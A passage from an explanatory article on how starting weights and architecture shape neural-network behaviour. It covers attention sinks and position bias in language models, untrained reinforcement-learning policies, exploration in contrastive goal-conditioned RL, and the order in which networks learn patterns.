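Even where the starting weights explain the match, they may have little practical effect. With enough inputs, a statistical test can detect a correlation far too small to matter. A rank correlation of 0.02, for example, means that two models put about 51% of pairs of inputs in the same order. Over 10,000 inputs, that would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but it would barely help predict what either model does. The test also used random inputs rather than the kind of text used to compute the training loss. It compares hidden values, so it does not show that a trained model still prefers the token it favoured at the start, although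 Li and colleagues summarise the finding that way.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that they could identify which model had written a text, even when the models had trained on exactly the same data. Sometimes a different random seed was enough to make the models distinguishable. But a recognisable style doesn't necessarily make a model better or worse at anything. To show an effect on useful behaviour, researchers would have to vary only the starting weights and find a consistent difference on a task.

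### Why models attend to the first token

Many trained language models pay heavy attention to the first token of their input, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Each layer has several heads, which calculate attention in parallel. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In the base version of LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% did on random tokens, so the meaning of the text can't be the main reason.

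The untrained architecture already treats the first token differently. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and at initialisation it gives them all nearly equal weight. If *v*_*j* is the vector that token *j* contributes, attention produces at position *i* the average

*o*_*i* = (1/*i*)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_*i*)

Suppose that these vectors are uncorrelated and that each entry has variance σ². The variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so

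Var(*o*_*i*) = (1/*i*²) × *i*σ² = σ²/*i*

The first token averages only itself, so it keeps the full variance σ². At position 100, the variance is σ²/100 and the standard deviation is σ/10. Li and colleagues measured the standard deviation at 32 positions in an untrained attention block, and it fell almost exactly as the formula predicts.

The attention weights are still about equal at this point, so this imbalance is not yet a sink. Li and colleagues tested whether it leads to one by training small LLaMA-2 models from scratch, with and without a correction. One model multiplied the average at position *i* by √*i*, which cancels the decline. Another multiplied it by √(*i*/*T*), where *T* is the maximum input length of 2,048 tokens. The uncorrected model developed sinks, the first correction made them much rarer, and the second nearly eliminated them. Both corrected models predicted text about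 as well as the uncorrected one.

The experiment is good evidence that how attention handles position contributes to sinks, but it does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the corrections stayed in place throughout training and so changed the architecture. The two corrections differ only by a constant factor of √2,048, or about 45, and they even out the variance across positions equally well at initialisation. Since one worked better than the other, the overall size of attention's output must matter too.

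In a follow-up, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, prevented the token at position 10 in the trained model Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it. Like a first token, it then had nothing to average with, and it became a new sink. Exaggerating how far that token's attention output differed from the average output also created a sink, but merely making the output larger did not.

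They found that in the first layer, the unusual vector of the first token strongly activates a particular MLP unit, which sends nearly all its output into a few entries of the vector. Those entries become so large that normalisation makes the others negligible, leaving the vector pointing in a nearly fixed direction that many heads in the next layer tend to attend to. But the MLP unit and the heads respond this way because of their trained weights. The intervention therefore shows what triggers a sink in a trained model, but not why training produced a network that reacts so strongly.

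Other researchers explain sinks by what they do for the model. A formula called softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues found that the first token can absorb this surplus harmlessly, because the vector it contributes to the average is small. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging blends the tokens' information too much.

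Attention sinks form only with training. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million weights for 20,000 steps and found that sinks appeared only after the first 1,000 to 2,000. Sinks came later and were less pronounced when the learning rate was lower, and did not appear when there was too little training data. Base models already have sinks, so they arise during training on the prediction loss, before any reward is applied.

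When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that does not force attention weights to add up to one, models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks. This result fits both explanations, because heads no longer have surplus attention to place, and attention no longer computes an average, so the variance no longer has to fall with position. The corrections in *Transformers Are Born Biased* separate the two explanations better, because they keep softmax and still reduce sinks. This suggests that surplus attention alone is not enough to produce strong sinks, at least in small models.

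Sinks also don't seem to be necessary for good predictions. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models of 152 million weights with an extra normalisation step after each head's averaging. This suppressed the sinks and lowered the average loss on held-out text from 2.78 to 2.74 over four seeds. The normalisation may serve the same function as a sink, so this does not refute Barbero and colleagues. The explanations are compatible, as Li, Jiang and colleagues say. Averaging can make the first token stand out, and training can then make use of that.

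### Position bias before training

Averaging also affects how much each part of the input can influence the output. Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle (known as "lost in the middle"). *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traced part of early tokens' advantage to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This rule shifts more influence towards the start with every layer.

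For example, with three input tokens and equal attention, the last token's output after one layer is the average of all three tokens. Its output after a second layer is the average of the three first-layer outputs. The first token makes up all of the first output, half of the second and a third of the last, so its total share is (1/3)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18. The second token's share is 5/18, and the last token's is 2/18.

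Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended this calculation to long inputs. After *H* layers of equal attention, the influence of a token at position *x*, as a fraction of the input's length, is proportional to

[ln(1/*x*)]^(*H*−1) / (*H* − 1)!

In a model with one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position, but with more layers it rises steeply towards the start. Residual connections add a second peak at the very end, because the last token's own vector can pass through every layer without being averaged. Both effects are much weaker for tokens in the middle.

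Chowdhury measured how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions altered the final vector in an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. Influence was high at both ends and low in the middle. Removing the model's position encoding, which researchers often blame for this pattern, made almost no difference. A trained copy had the same broad pattern, with added spikes, including at the boundaries between documents.

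This is good evidence that the pattern exists at initialisation, but weaker evidence that it causes the failures of trained models. Chowdhury acknowledges that influence in this sense is not the same as retrieving a fact correctly. Training also increased the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. It may favour the two ends independently of the initial bias, for example because recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one.

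Chowdhury goes too far in also calling this geometry the true origin of attention sinks. In an untrained model, the first token gains influence through many layers of nearly equal attention. In a sink, a single head gives one token far more than an equal share of its attention, and Gu and colleagues saw that only after training had begun.

Other work on trained models suggests that the architecture contributes to position bias. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) used attention and residual connections together to predict the influence of each position. Across 30 combinations of models and data sets, their predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than those of a method that ignored residual connections. But Chowdhury points out that they measured the strength of the residual connections in trained models.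 The accuracy of the predictions therefore shows how architecture and learned weights together produce position bias, but not how much of the bias existed before training.

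## What a reinforcement learner does before its first reward

Untrained agents have biases too, such as a tendency to drift in nearly straight lines. Some agents learn a good deal before they first succeed at their task.

### Straight lines and random walks

Consider an agent on a flat surface whose network takes its position as input and gives its next movement as output. Adamczyk proved a limit on how far such an agent can stray from a straight line. If *s*₀ is the starting position, *s*_*t* is the position after *t* steps and *c* is the first action, then

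|(*s*_*t* − *s*₀) − *ct*| ≤ ½ δ *L*_a *L*_π *t*²

The left side is the distance between the agent and the point it would have reached by repeating its first action *t* times. On the right, δ is the furthest the agent can move in one step, *L*_a limits how much a change of action can change the next position, and *L*_π, which is smaller for smoother networks, limits how quickly the network's action can change with position.

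The proof adds up small shifts in the agent's position. After *t* steps the agent is at most δ*t* from its start, so its current action differs from its first by at most *L*_πδ*t*. That difference can shift its next position by at most *L*_a*L*_πδ*t*. The sum of these bounds over all the steps is proportional to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*t* − 1), which is less than *t*²/2.

For example, suppose the agent moves at most 0.1 units per step, its first action is a full step, *L*_a is 1 and *L*_π is 0.05. After 10 steps, the straight path is 1 unit long and the agent is at most 0.25 units from its end. After 40 steps, the path is 4 units long, but the agent could be up to 4 units from its end, so the bound no longer constrains the agent's direction.

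These assumptions suit a dot moving on a plane better than a robot. An action must always have the same effect in the same state, and two agents that take the same action in different places must not move further apart. The proof also assumes that repeating an action produces steady motion. But a constant push on a walking robot's knee does not move its body at a constant speed, and a small difference in balance can grow quickly. When such differences grow, the bound grows exponentially.

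An agent that drifts in a straight line explores badly. If it returns to the same starting point after each trial and nothing adds noise to its actions, it repeats the same path every time. Adamczyk compared this with the opposite extreme, an agent that gets a new random network at every step, so its successive actions are unrelated and it wanders. With steps 0.1 units long, the straight-line agent would be 10 units from its start after 100 steps, while the wandering agent would typically be about 1 unit away.

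With ReLU networks, the wandering agent takes larger steps the further it is from the origin, so long excursions are more common than in an ordinary random walk. Adamczyk derives a long-run density that falls as 1/*r*^*d* at distance *r* in *d* dimensions and treats it as a stationary distribution, which it can't be in unlimited space. The volume of a thin shell at distance *r* grows as *r*^(*d*−1), so the probability in each shell falls only as 1/*r*, and the total over all distances is infinite.

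In Adamczyk's main simulation, a barrier with one narrow hallway divided the space. Agents with a fixed network often missed the hallway, because a small error in direction could send them into the wall. Agents with a new network at every step got through, but slowly. A hybrid that kept one network for the first *n* steps and then redrew it at every step explored more effectively than either. Adamczyk gives no success rates, and the recommended *n* depends on how far away the interesting states are, which a designer may not know. The simulation is a toy illustration of how the choice of random policy affects exploration, and it involves no learning.

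### How the first actions affect learning

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies, from a single hopping leg to a humanoid. They varied over 50 design choices to see how these affected learning. One of their most surprising results was how much the initial policy mattered, since published work rarely mentioned it.

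Each action in these tasks is a set of numbers between −1 and 1. The policy gives an average and a standard deviation, and the agent draws its action from a bell curve with those values. Agents learned best when the initial average was close to zero whatever the agent observed, and the initial standard deviation was fairly small. A standard deviation of 0.5 worked best for every body except the hopping leg, which did better with a higher one. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer alone raised the humanoid's score by 66%. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making these weights 100 times smaller.

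That score is the average of tests the researchers ran on each agent every 100,000 steps during training, so an agent that learned faster got a higher score even if it finished at the same level as a slower one. The 66% is good evidence that the first actions affect how quickly an agent learns, but it doesn't show how much they affect what it can eventually do.

*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) reports a similar effect with TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state and adds a little noise to it. Because the noise is small, the starting weights largely determine the first actions. If these actions are too spread out, the environment clips many of them to its upper or lower limit. Such an agent spends much of its early training acting at these extremes, which may be why a smaller initial spread helps.

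The researchers also found that two ways of drawing the starting weights, LeCun and orthogonal initialisation, led to almost identical learning in every environment when they produced similar initial actions. This suggests that starting weights affect learning mainly through the initial actions they produce. In another comparison, orthogonal initialisation learned faster and reached better final performance than every alternative, so the choice of starting weights can matter beyond early training.

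Engineers can also avoid relying on the untrained policy. One common method fills the agent's memory with actions drawn uniformly at random, 10,000 of them in the TD3 experiments, before the policy starts choosing actions. Shrinking the last layer's weights has a related effect, because the policy's initial actions then depend little on its observations. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks, agents learned faster when the network's own structure had little influence on their initial behaviour.

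### Architectures that work with random weights

An untrained policy is sometimes already good at its task. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated large numbers of small networks with random weights and tested them on classic control problems without training. Many performed well. They concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial, so success on those benchmarks may not be due to reward.

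Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tried to find architectures that could do harder tasks without training. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, so that its behaviour would depend mostly on which units were connected and which activation functions they used. They then searched for good architectures as follows:

1. Start with a population of very small networks.
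2. Test each network with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and record the reward it earns each time.
3. Rank the networks, favouring those with high reward and few connections.
4. Make new networks from the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing an activation function, and return to step 2.

The table gives the average reward over 100 trials for the best architectures the researchers found and for ordinary networks with a fixed, hand-designed layout. The weights are random in the first two columns of scores. In the third, the researchers picked the best shared weight, and in the last they trained each weight separately.

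| Task | Architecture | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | Searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swing up a pole | Ordinary | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walk on two legs | Searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walk on two legs | Ordinary | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Drive a racing car | Searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
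| Drive a racing car | Ordinary | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

When every connection had the same random weight, the searched networks did far better than the ordinary ones on all three tasks. Once every weight was trained, the searched networks were only slightly better on the pole task, and the ordinary ones were slightly better on the other two.

The pole network is small enough to understand. It has to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart that holds it along a track. Some of the network's connections push the cart back towards the centre when it strays, and one unit pushes the cart when the pole is still. As the cart approaches the edge, the centring force slows it down and the pole begins to swing. The swinging switches off the unit's push, so the cart snaps back towards the centre and the pole swings up. This swing-up depends on opposing forces, so their exact strength matters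 little.

The signs of the weights matter much more. When each connection has its own random weight, some forces that should oppose each other no longer do, and the networks fail. Gaier and Ha first tried to search with separate random weights and thought they had succeeded, until they found a bug that had given every connection the same random weight.

Reward had selected these networks' architectures, although it had not changed their weights. The search for the pole task ran for 1,024 generations of 192 networks, or nearly 200,000 evaluations, each at six different weights. A network from the eighth generation still performed badly at nearly every weight. The skill therefore appeared before any weight training but after selection by reward, so it does not meet the definition. Gaier and Ha compare their networks to ducklings, which can swim soon after they hatch, an ability that natural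 selection produced in much the same way.

A similar result is possible without a shared weight. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an algorithm that leaves every random weight in a standard network unchanged and learns which connections to keep. It can find a subnetwork that works well, but only with those particular weights. Here too, training selects the network's structure.

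### Learning before the first success

Many tasks give no reward until the agent has done something difficult, such as putting a block in a bin. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained simulated robot arms on such tasks without any reward. They gave the agent one observation of the finished task, such as the block already in the correct bin, but no demonstrations, easier goals or measure of how close it was to the goal.

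The method, single-goal contrastive RL, has two parts. A policy chooses actions for a given target, and a critic estimates which actions lead to which later states. The critic turns a state *s* and action *a* into one vector, φ(*s*, *a*), and a possible later state *s*_*f* into another, ψ(*s*_*f*). Its estimate is the dot product φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*s*_*f*), which is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Training repeats three steps:

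1. The policy runs one trial with the real goal *g* as its target, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The critic trains on the stored trials. For a given state and action, it has to pick out a state that really came later in the same trial from a set of others.
3. The policy trains to choose actions that the critic rates highly for reaching a target. In this step the targets are many different states, not only *g*.

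If *s*₁ is the state that really came later and *s*₂ to *s*_*N* are the others, the critic's main loss is

−log [ *e*^(φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*s*₁)) / Σ_*j* *e*^(φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*s*_*j*)) ]

This loss does not depend on whether the trial succeeded. Even a trial in which the arm moves without touching anything gives the critic data on which movements lead to which positions.

To measure how hard the three robot tasks were, Liu and colleagues first tested a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. It never succeeded on any of them in 75 million steps, or 600,000 trials, per task. Contrastive RL, averaged over five seeds, first succeeded after 3,197 trials at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg into a hole. After 600,000 straight failures, the random policy's true success rate on each task is very probably below one in 200,000, which would give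 it at most about an 8% chance of a success within 15,895 trials.

A uniformly random policy is a weak baseline, however, because its movements tend to cancel out, so a comparison with other learning algorithms is more informative. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of a standard algorithm called SAC, including one with a reward for success and one with a detailed reward for progress, and a method that sets its own subgoals. Apart from the subgoal method on a simple maze, these rarely reached the goal. Contrastive RL also did better when it trained with only the hard goal than when it trained on a human-designed range of easy and difficult goals.

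Liu and colleagues watched the agent at regular points in training. Before its first success, the robot arm learned to move its hand to different places, then nudge and slide the object, and later pick it up. Some of this order is unavoidable, since an arm can't lift a block that it can't reach. It is harder to explain why the agent got beyond moving its hand when nothing rewarded it for touching the block. It also did things that did not obviously help, such as punching the lid until it flipped over and pushing the block far away.

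Agents trained with different seeds all learned to solve the robot tasks, but not always in the same way. On the bin task, one agent slid the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it over into the other bin. Another picked the block up and gently dropped it in. A third used either method, depending on how close the block started to the wall. The goal observation did not specify a method, so the choice must have come from the starting weights or from chance events during training. The seed influences both, and the agents' first 10,000 actions were random, so the experiment can't separate the two.

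### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, because before the agent has reached the goal, the critic has no good information about how to get there, and no part of the algorithm is designed to seek out new states. They ruled out the explanation that the policy was simply specialising in its single goal, since training it only on that goal made it worse. The form of the critic also mattered. Exploration failed when they replaced the two vectors with a single network that took the state, action and target together.

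Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation based on those vectors. Suppose that training makes φ(*s*, *a*) equal to the average of ψ(*s*_*f*) over the states that follow. The critic's estimate for the goal is then

φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*g*) = average of ψ(*s*_*f*)·ψ(*g*)

An action therefore gets a high estimate if it leads to states whose vectors resemble the goal's. In effect, the agent maximises a reward equal to ψ(*s*)·ψ(*g*), the similarity between its current state and the goal in its own representation. It does this even when the critic's representation gives a state far from the goal a vector similar to the goal's.

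Such a reward could easily trap the agent in a place that merely resembled the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, the critic's training prevents this. At the start, they say, all states have nearly the same vector, so they all look like the goal. The critic is trained to tell states apart, and a component they all share doesn't help with that. Each update leaves the shared component unchanged and lengthens the parts that differ. The algorithm then scales the vector back to length 1, which shrinks the shared component.

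For example, a vector of length 1 might have a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction and one of about 0.44 at right angles to it. If an update lengthens the second component to 0.6, the vector's length becomes √(0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.08. Scaling it back to 1 reduces the component towards the goal from 0.9 to about 0.83. As the updates continue, that component falls towards zero, and the agent is no longer drawn to the states it has visited. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent goes to them next.

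Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the later states that the critic must pick out, and training moves the vectors along the successful path towards ψ(*g*). The agent then returns to that path. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this in their experiments but could not prove that it always happens. Liu and colleagues had already found that once the agent succeeded regularly, it moved the object to fewer new positions.

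Interventions on the vectors give the best evidence for this account. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more and often detoured through the patch even on trials where it reached the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the opposite of the goal's vector, −ψ(*g*), the agent avoided the room and found another route. After they moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training, it went to the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, although a shorter path led to the goal itself.

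### Whether neural networks cause the exploration

The effect does not require a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced it using a table that stored a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state, which they updated directly with the contrastive loss. They tested this version on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three places without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the agent first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most became the least similar to the goal, but afterwards they became the most similar.

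The behaviour requires representing states as vectors. When the researchers stored a single number for each pair of states instead, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and its success rate stayed low. Changing one state's vector alters its similarity to many other states at once, whereas changing one of the separate numbers affects only that pair.

The researchers also gave the tabular version the result of every action, so it did not have to learn these results, and they started every state with almost the same vector. In the original algorithm, the similar vectors come from the untrained network. Untrained ReLU networks tend to give different inputs similar vectors, as the language models with a favourite token did, and this may be why a new agent represents every state as similar to the goal. The tabular version therefore shows that a network isn't necessary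 if something else provides the same starting point, but the starting point itself may still matter.

The theory also doesn't exactly match the original experiments, because its proof relies on scaling every vector to length 1, which Liu and colleagues didn't do. Bastankhah and colleagues did scale the vectors in their own experiments, and in the bin task they again saw the arm move towards regions that resembled the goal, after which those regions stopped resembling it. Something similar probably happened in the original runs, but the proof doesn't establish that.

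Networks also affect how well the agent explores. When a network learns that one state is not the goal, it tends to lower the similarity of nearby states too, so the agent doesn't need to visit every one. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding a random, irrelevant signal to one room of a maze. An agent with a bonus for novelty visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and signal, while the contrastive agent visited 36%. The contrastive agent was not simply exploring less, because in the plain maze it covered 90% and the novelty-bonus agent covered 82%.

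The size of the network can change which behaviours an agent learns from exploration, even if the exploration doesn't originate in the network. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth of contrastive RL networks to as many as 1,024 layers, whereas most work in reinforcement learning uses two to five. Performance on simulated movement and manipulation tasks rose 2- to 50-fold, and the deeper networks learned qualitatively different behaviours.

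### What "without reward" means here

Liu and colleagues' agent never received a reward from its environment or a signal of whether a trial had succeeded. The researchers checked for success only to measure performance. But a person had chosen a goal for the agent, and it trained to maximise the time it spent there. Liu and colleagues point out that in a setting with a finite number of separate states, this objective is the same as an ordinary reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With this method, nobody has to score the agent's behaviour, and learning can begin before the first success.

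The agent learns to push a block before it receives any external reward or has any success, but by then the implicit reward has already favoured actions that lead towards states resembling the goal. This cannot explain why an untrained agent drifts in a straight line, because that agent has had no training.

The agent's tendency to explore depends little on its particular goal. Bastankhah and colleagues set the tabular agent's goal to a random vector that matched no state in the maze. The agent still went from room to room until it had covered all of them. By then every state was equally unlike the goal, and the agent wandered at random. The same may not hold for agents with neural networks. When Liu and colleagues gave one an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left a fair part of the maze unexplored.

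## Why networks learn some things before others

When the contrastive agent's network learned that one state was not the goal, it also lowered the similarity between nearby states and the goal. Gradient descent has such side effects whenever different inputs share weights. A network also learns some patterns before others, so it can develop a behaviour that its loss never favoured and lose it later in training.

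### How one correction changes other answers

Suppose a network gives a single number *f*(*x*) for an input *x*, and one step of training corrects that number. Write ∇*f*(*x*) for the list of how much *f*(*x*) would change with each weight. By the chain rule, the step changes the weights by

Δθ = −η [∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*)] ∇*f*(*x*)

Another input *x*′ passes through the same weights, so its answer changes as well. To find the change, multiply each weight's shift by that weight's effect on *f*(*x*′) and add up the results:

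Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −η *K*(*x*′, *x*) ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*), where *K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*f*(*x*′)·∇*f*(*x*)

The approximation leaves out terms proportional to η², which are negligible for small steps. *K* measures how much changing the weights to raise one answer also raises the other. It is large if the same weights push both answers in the same direction, zero if the answers depend on different weights, and negative if raising one answer lowers the other. Researchers call it the neural tangent kernel, after *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

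For example, suppose a model scores whether an animal can fly by adding two weights, one for being an animal and one for its species. The canary's score depends on the "animal" and "canary" weights, so *K*(canary, canary) = 2. The salmon's score shares only the "animal" weight with the canary's, so *K*(salmon, canary) = 1. A training step that raises the canary's score therefore raises the salmon's by half as much, even though the loss for that step included only the canary.

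In a language model, *x* has a score for every token, so *K* becomes a table with a row and a column for each token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this version of the formula. It has an extra factor because the probabilities must add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers others.

*K* can change as the weights change. A theorem restated in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) shows that *K* stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the theorem's other assumptions, including infinitesimally small steps and weights that hardly move from their starting values. Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that *K* stayed fairly stable during training on handwritten digits.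 For fine-tuned language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for a weaker claim, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same.

If *K* is constant, it also determines the order of learning. For example, if *K* is 1 for each of two inputs with itself and 0.8 between them, then under a squared-error loss the average of their errors shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while the difference shrinks at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network therefore fits the average of the two targets long before it fits the difference between them. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves more generally that, in networks with far more weights than they need, the error splits into patterns that each shrink at their own rate. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother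 patterns shrink faster.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

When a network starts from very small weights, *K* changes during training and the order of learning becomes sharper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked this out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network can compute only functions that a single layer can, but it learns them quite differently.

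They divided the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the training data link them. Let *p* be the network's weight from a mode's inputs to the hidden layer, and *q* its weight from there to the outputs. The network's version of the mode has strength *a* = *pq*, and training lowers the error ½(*s* − *pq*)². With very small steps, gradient descent gives

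d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*) and d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

By the product rule, d*a*/d*t* = (*p*² + *q*²)(*s* − *a*). If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so *p*² + *q*² = 2*a* and

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

One unit of *t* is 1/η passes through the training data. While *a* is small it grows slowly, because the size of each layer's correction depends on the other layer's weight. Growth then speeds up, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Integrating from the starting value *a*₀ to *s*/2 gives the time to half strength:

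*t* = (1/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half strength at *t* = 1.33 and a mode of strength 1 at *t* = 3.45. At *t* = 2, the network has learned 98% of the stronger mode and only 5% of the weaker one. Smaller starting weights make this stage last longer. If *a*₀ is one millionth, the times are 2.49 and 6.91, and the gap between them roughly doubles. A network with a single layer of weights has no such stage, because all its modes reach half strength together, at *t* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

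These formulas are exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. In simulations, networks with small random weights came close to the predicted curves. A network with tanh units also came close on one task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

### Temporary false generalisations

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) trained the same kind of network to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. During training, the network's score for "a salmon can fly" rose well above zero and then fell back, although the training data never changed and never included a fish that could fly.

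A smaller example shows why. Suppose a canary and a salmon have four properties in common, and in addition the canary can fly and the salmon can swim. Each correct property has a target of 1 and each incorrect one a target of 0. These data contain a mode of strength 3 for what the animals share and a mode of strength 1 for what distinguishes them. A network that has learned only the shared mode treats each animal as the average of the two, so it gives both a score of 0.5 for flying. The second mode then adds 0.5 for the canary and subtracts 0.5 for the salmon. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the strengths the network has reached, the salmon's score for flying is

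*a*₁/6 − *a*₂/2

When both strengths start at 0.001, the score rises to about 0.47 at *t* = 2 and falls to 0.02 by *t* = 5.

The loss included this answer on every pass through the data, and a higher value always meant a larger error. The value rose anyway because learning the shared mode corrects many other answers. It reduces the total squared error from 10 to 1, and half of the remaining error is new, coming from the false answers that salmon fly and canaries swim. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the false answer but not selection *for* it.

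The false answer is an example of the one-step side effect. The two animals' input codes don't overlap, so *K*(salmon, canary) for flying equals the dot product of their hidden-layer vectors. It starts near zero and rises to about 1.5 as the network learns what the animals have in common. From then on, corrections to the canary's score for flying also change the salmon's. A network with a single layer of weights has no hidden layer, and Saxe and colleagues proved that it never makes this kind of temporary error.

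They also showed that when data have a tree-like structure, broad distinctions have larger strengths than fine ones. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and then individual species. Earlier simulations of networks with activation functions had shown the same order. Young children also tend to learn broad categories first, and some believe things they can't have observed, such as that worms have bones. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that children learn by anything like gradient descent.

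### Simple functions first in larger networks

No exact solutions exist for the networks that people use in practice, so the evidence comes mainly from measurements during training. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made by adding ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned from 200 evenly spaced points and fitted the low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times taller than the lowest. The linear network always learns a stronger pattern first, so this result suggests that the size of a pattern can't be the only thing that determines the order.

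After training, random changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. This suggests that relatively few weight settings produce fine detail, which fits the simplicity bias of networks with random weights.

In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the target values for handwritten digits and tested the network against the original values. A low-frequency wave hurt the network's best performance, but a high-frequency one made little difference. With the high-frequency wave, the network came close to the original values early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the wave. The loss measured only how well the network fit the altered targets, so its early success was a by-product of learning low frequencies before high ones. Rahaman and colleagues proved a theorem about how quickly high frequencies fade in the function a ReLU network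 computes, but their evidence for the order of learning is experimental, supported by an informal argument.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which makes its decision from a weighted sum of the pixels. Their measure is

μ = *I*(*F*; *Y*) − *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*)

Here *F* is the network's answer, *Y* the correct label and *L* the linear classifier's answer. *I*(*F*; *Y*) is the information the network's answer gives about the label, and *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*) is the part that remains once the linear classifier's answer is known. So μ is the part of the network's success the linear classifier can account for.

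One task divided ten kinds of photograph into two groups of five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. This comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because the researchers searched for the one that best fitted the network. But they found similar behaviour on tasks with a single best linear classifier, which required no search.

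As the network went on to learn more complex distinctions, the linear classifier still accounted for about as much of its success as before. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this kind of retention occurs in a simplified setting, but for ordinary networks they only measured it.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) that behaviours learned early in training can weaken. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on artificial ones, including photographs of one class edited so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these edited images to the new class. A network that ignored the edits would choose the new class much less often than the 10% expected from random guessing.

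They also made images that had the right averages and correlations for a class but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the artificial airplanes and dogs look nothing like the real things. Early in training, some networks classified images that had the right pixel values but no correlations more accurately than they classified real photographs. By the end, accuracy on artificial images had often fallen below chance. The decline was much smaller for handwritten digits, where averages and correlations are enough to make a recognisable picture.

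These results don't necessarily contradict the retention that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because the two groups tested different things. On real photographs, a network can keep giving a linear classifier's answers while relying on other features. The change shows up on artificial images that lack those other features.

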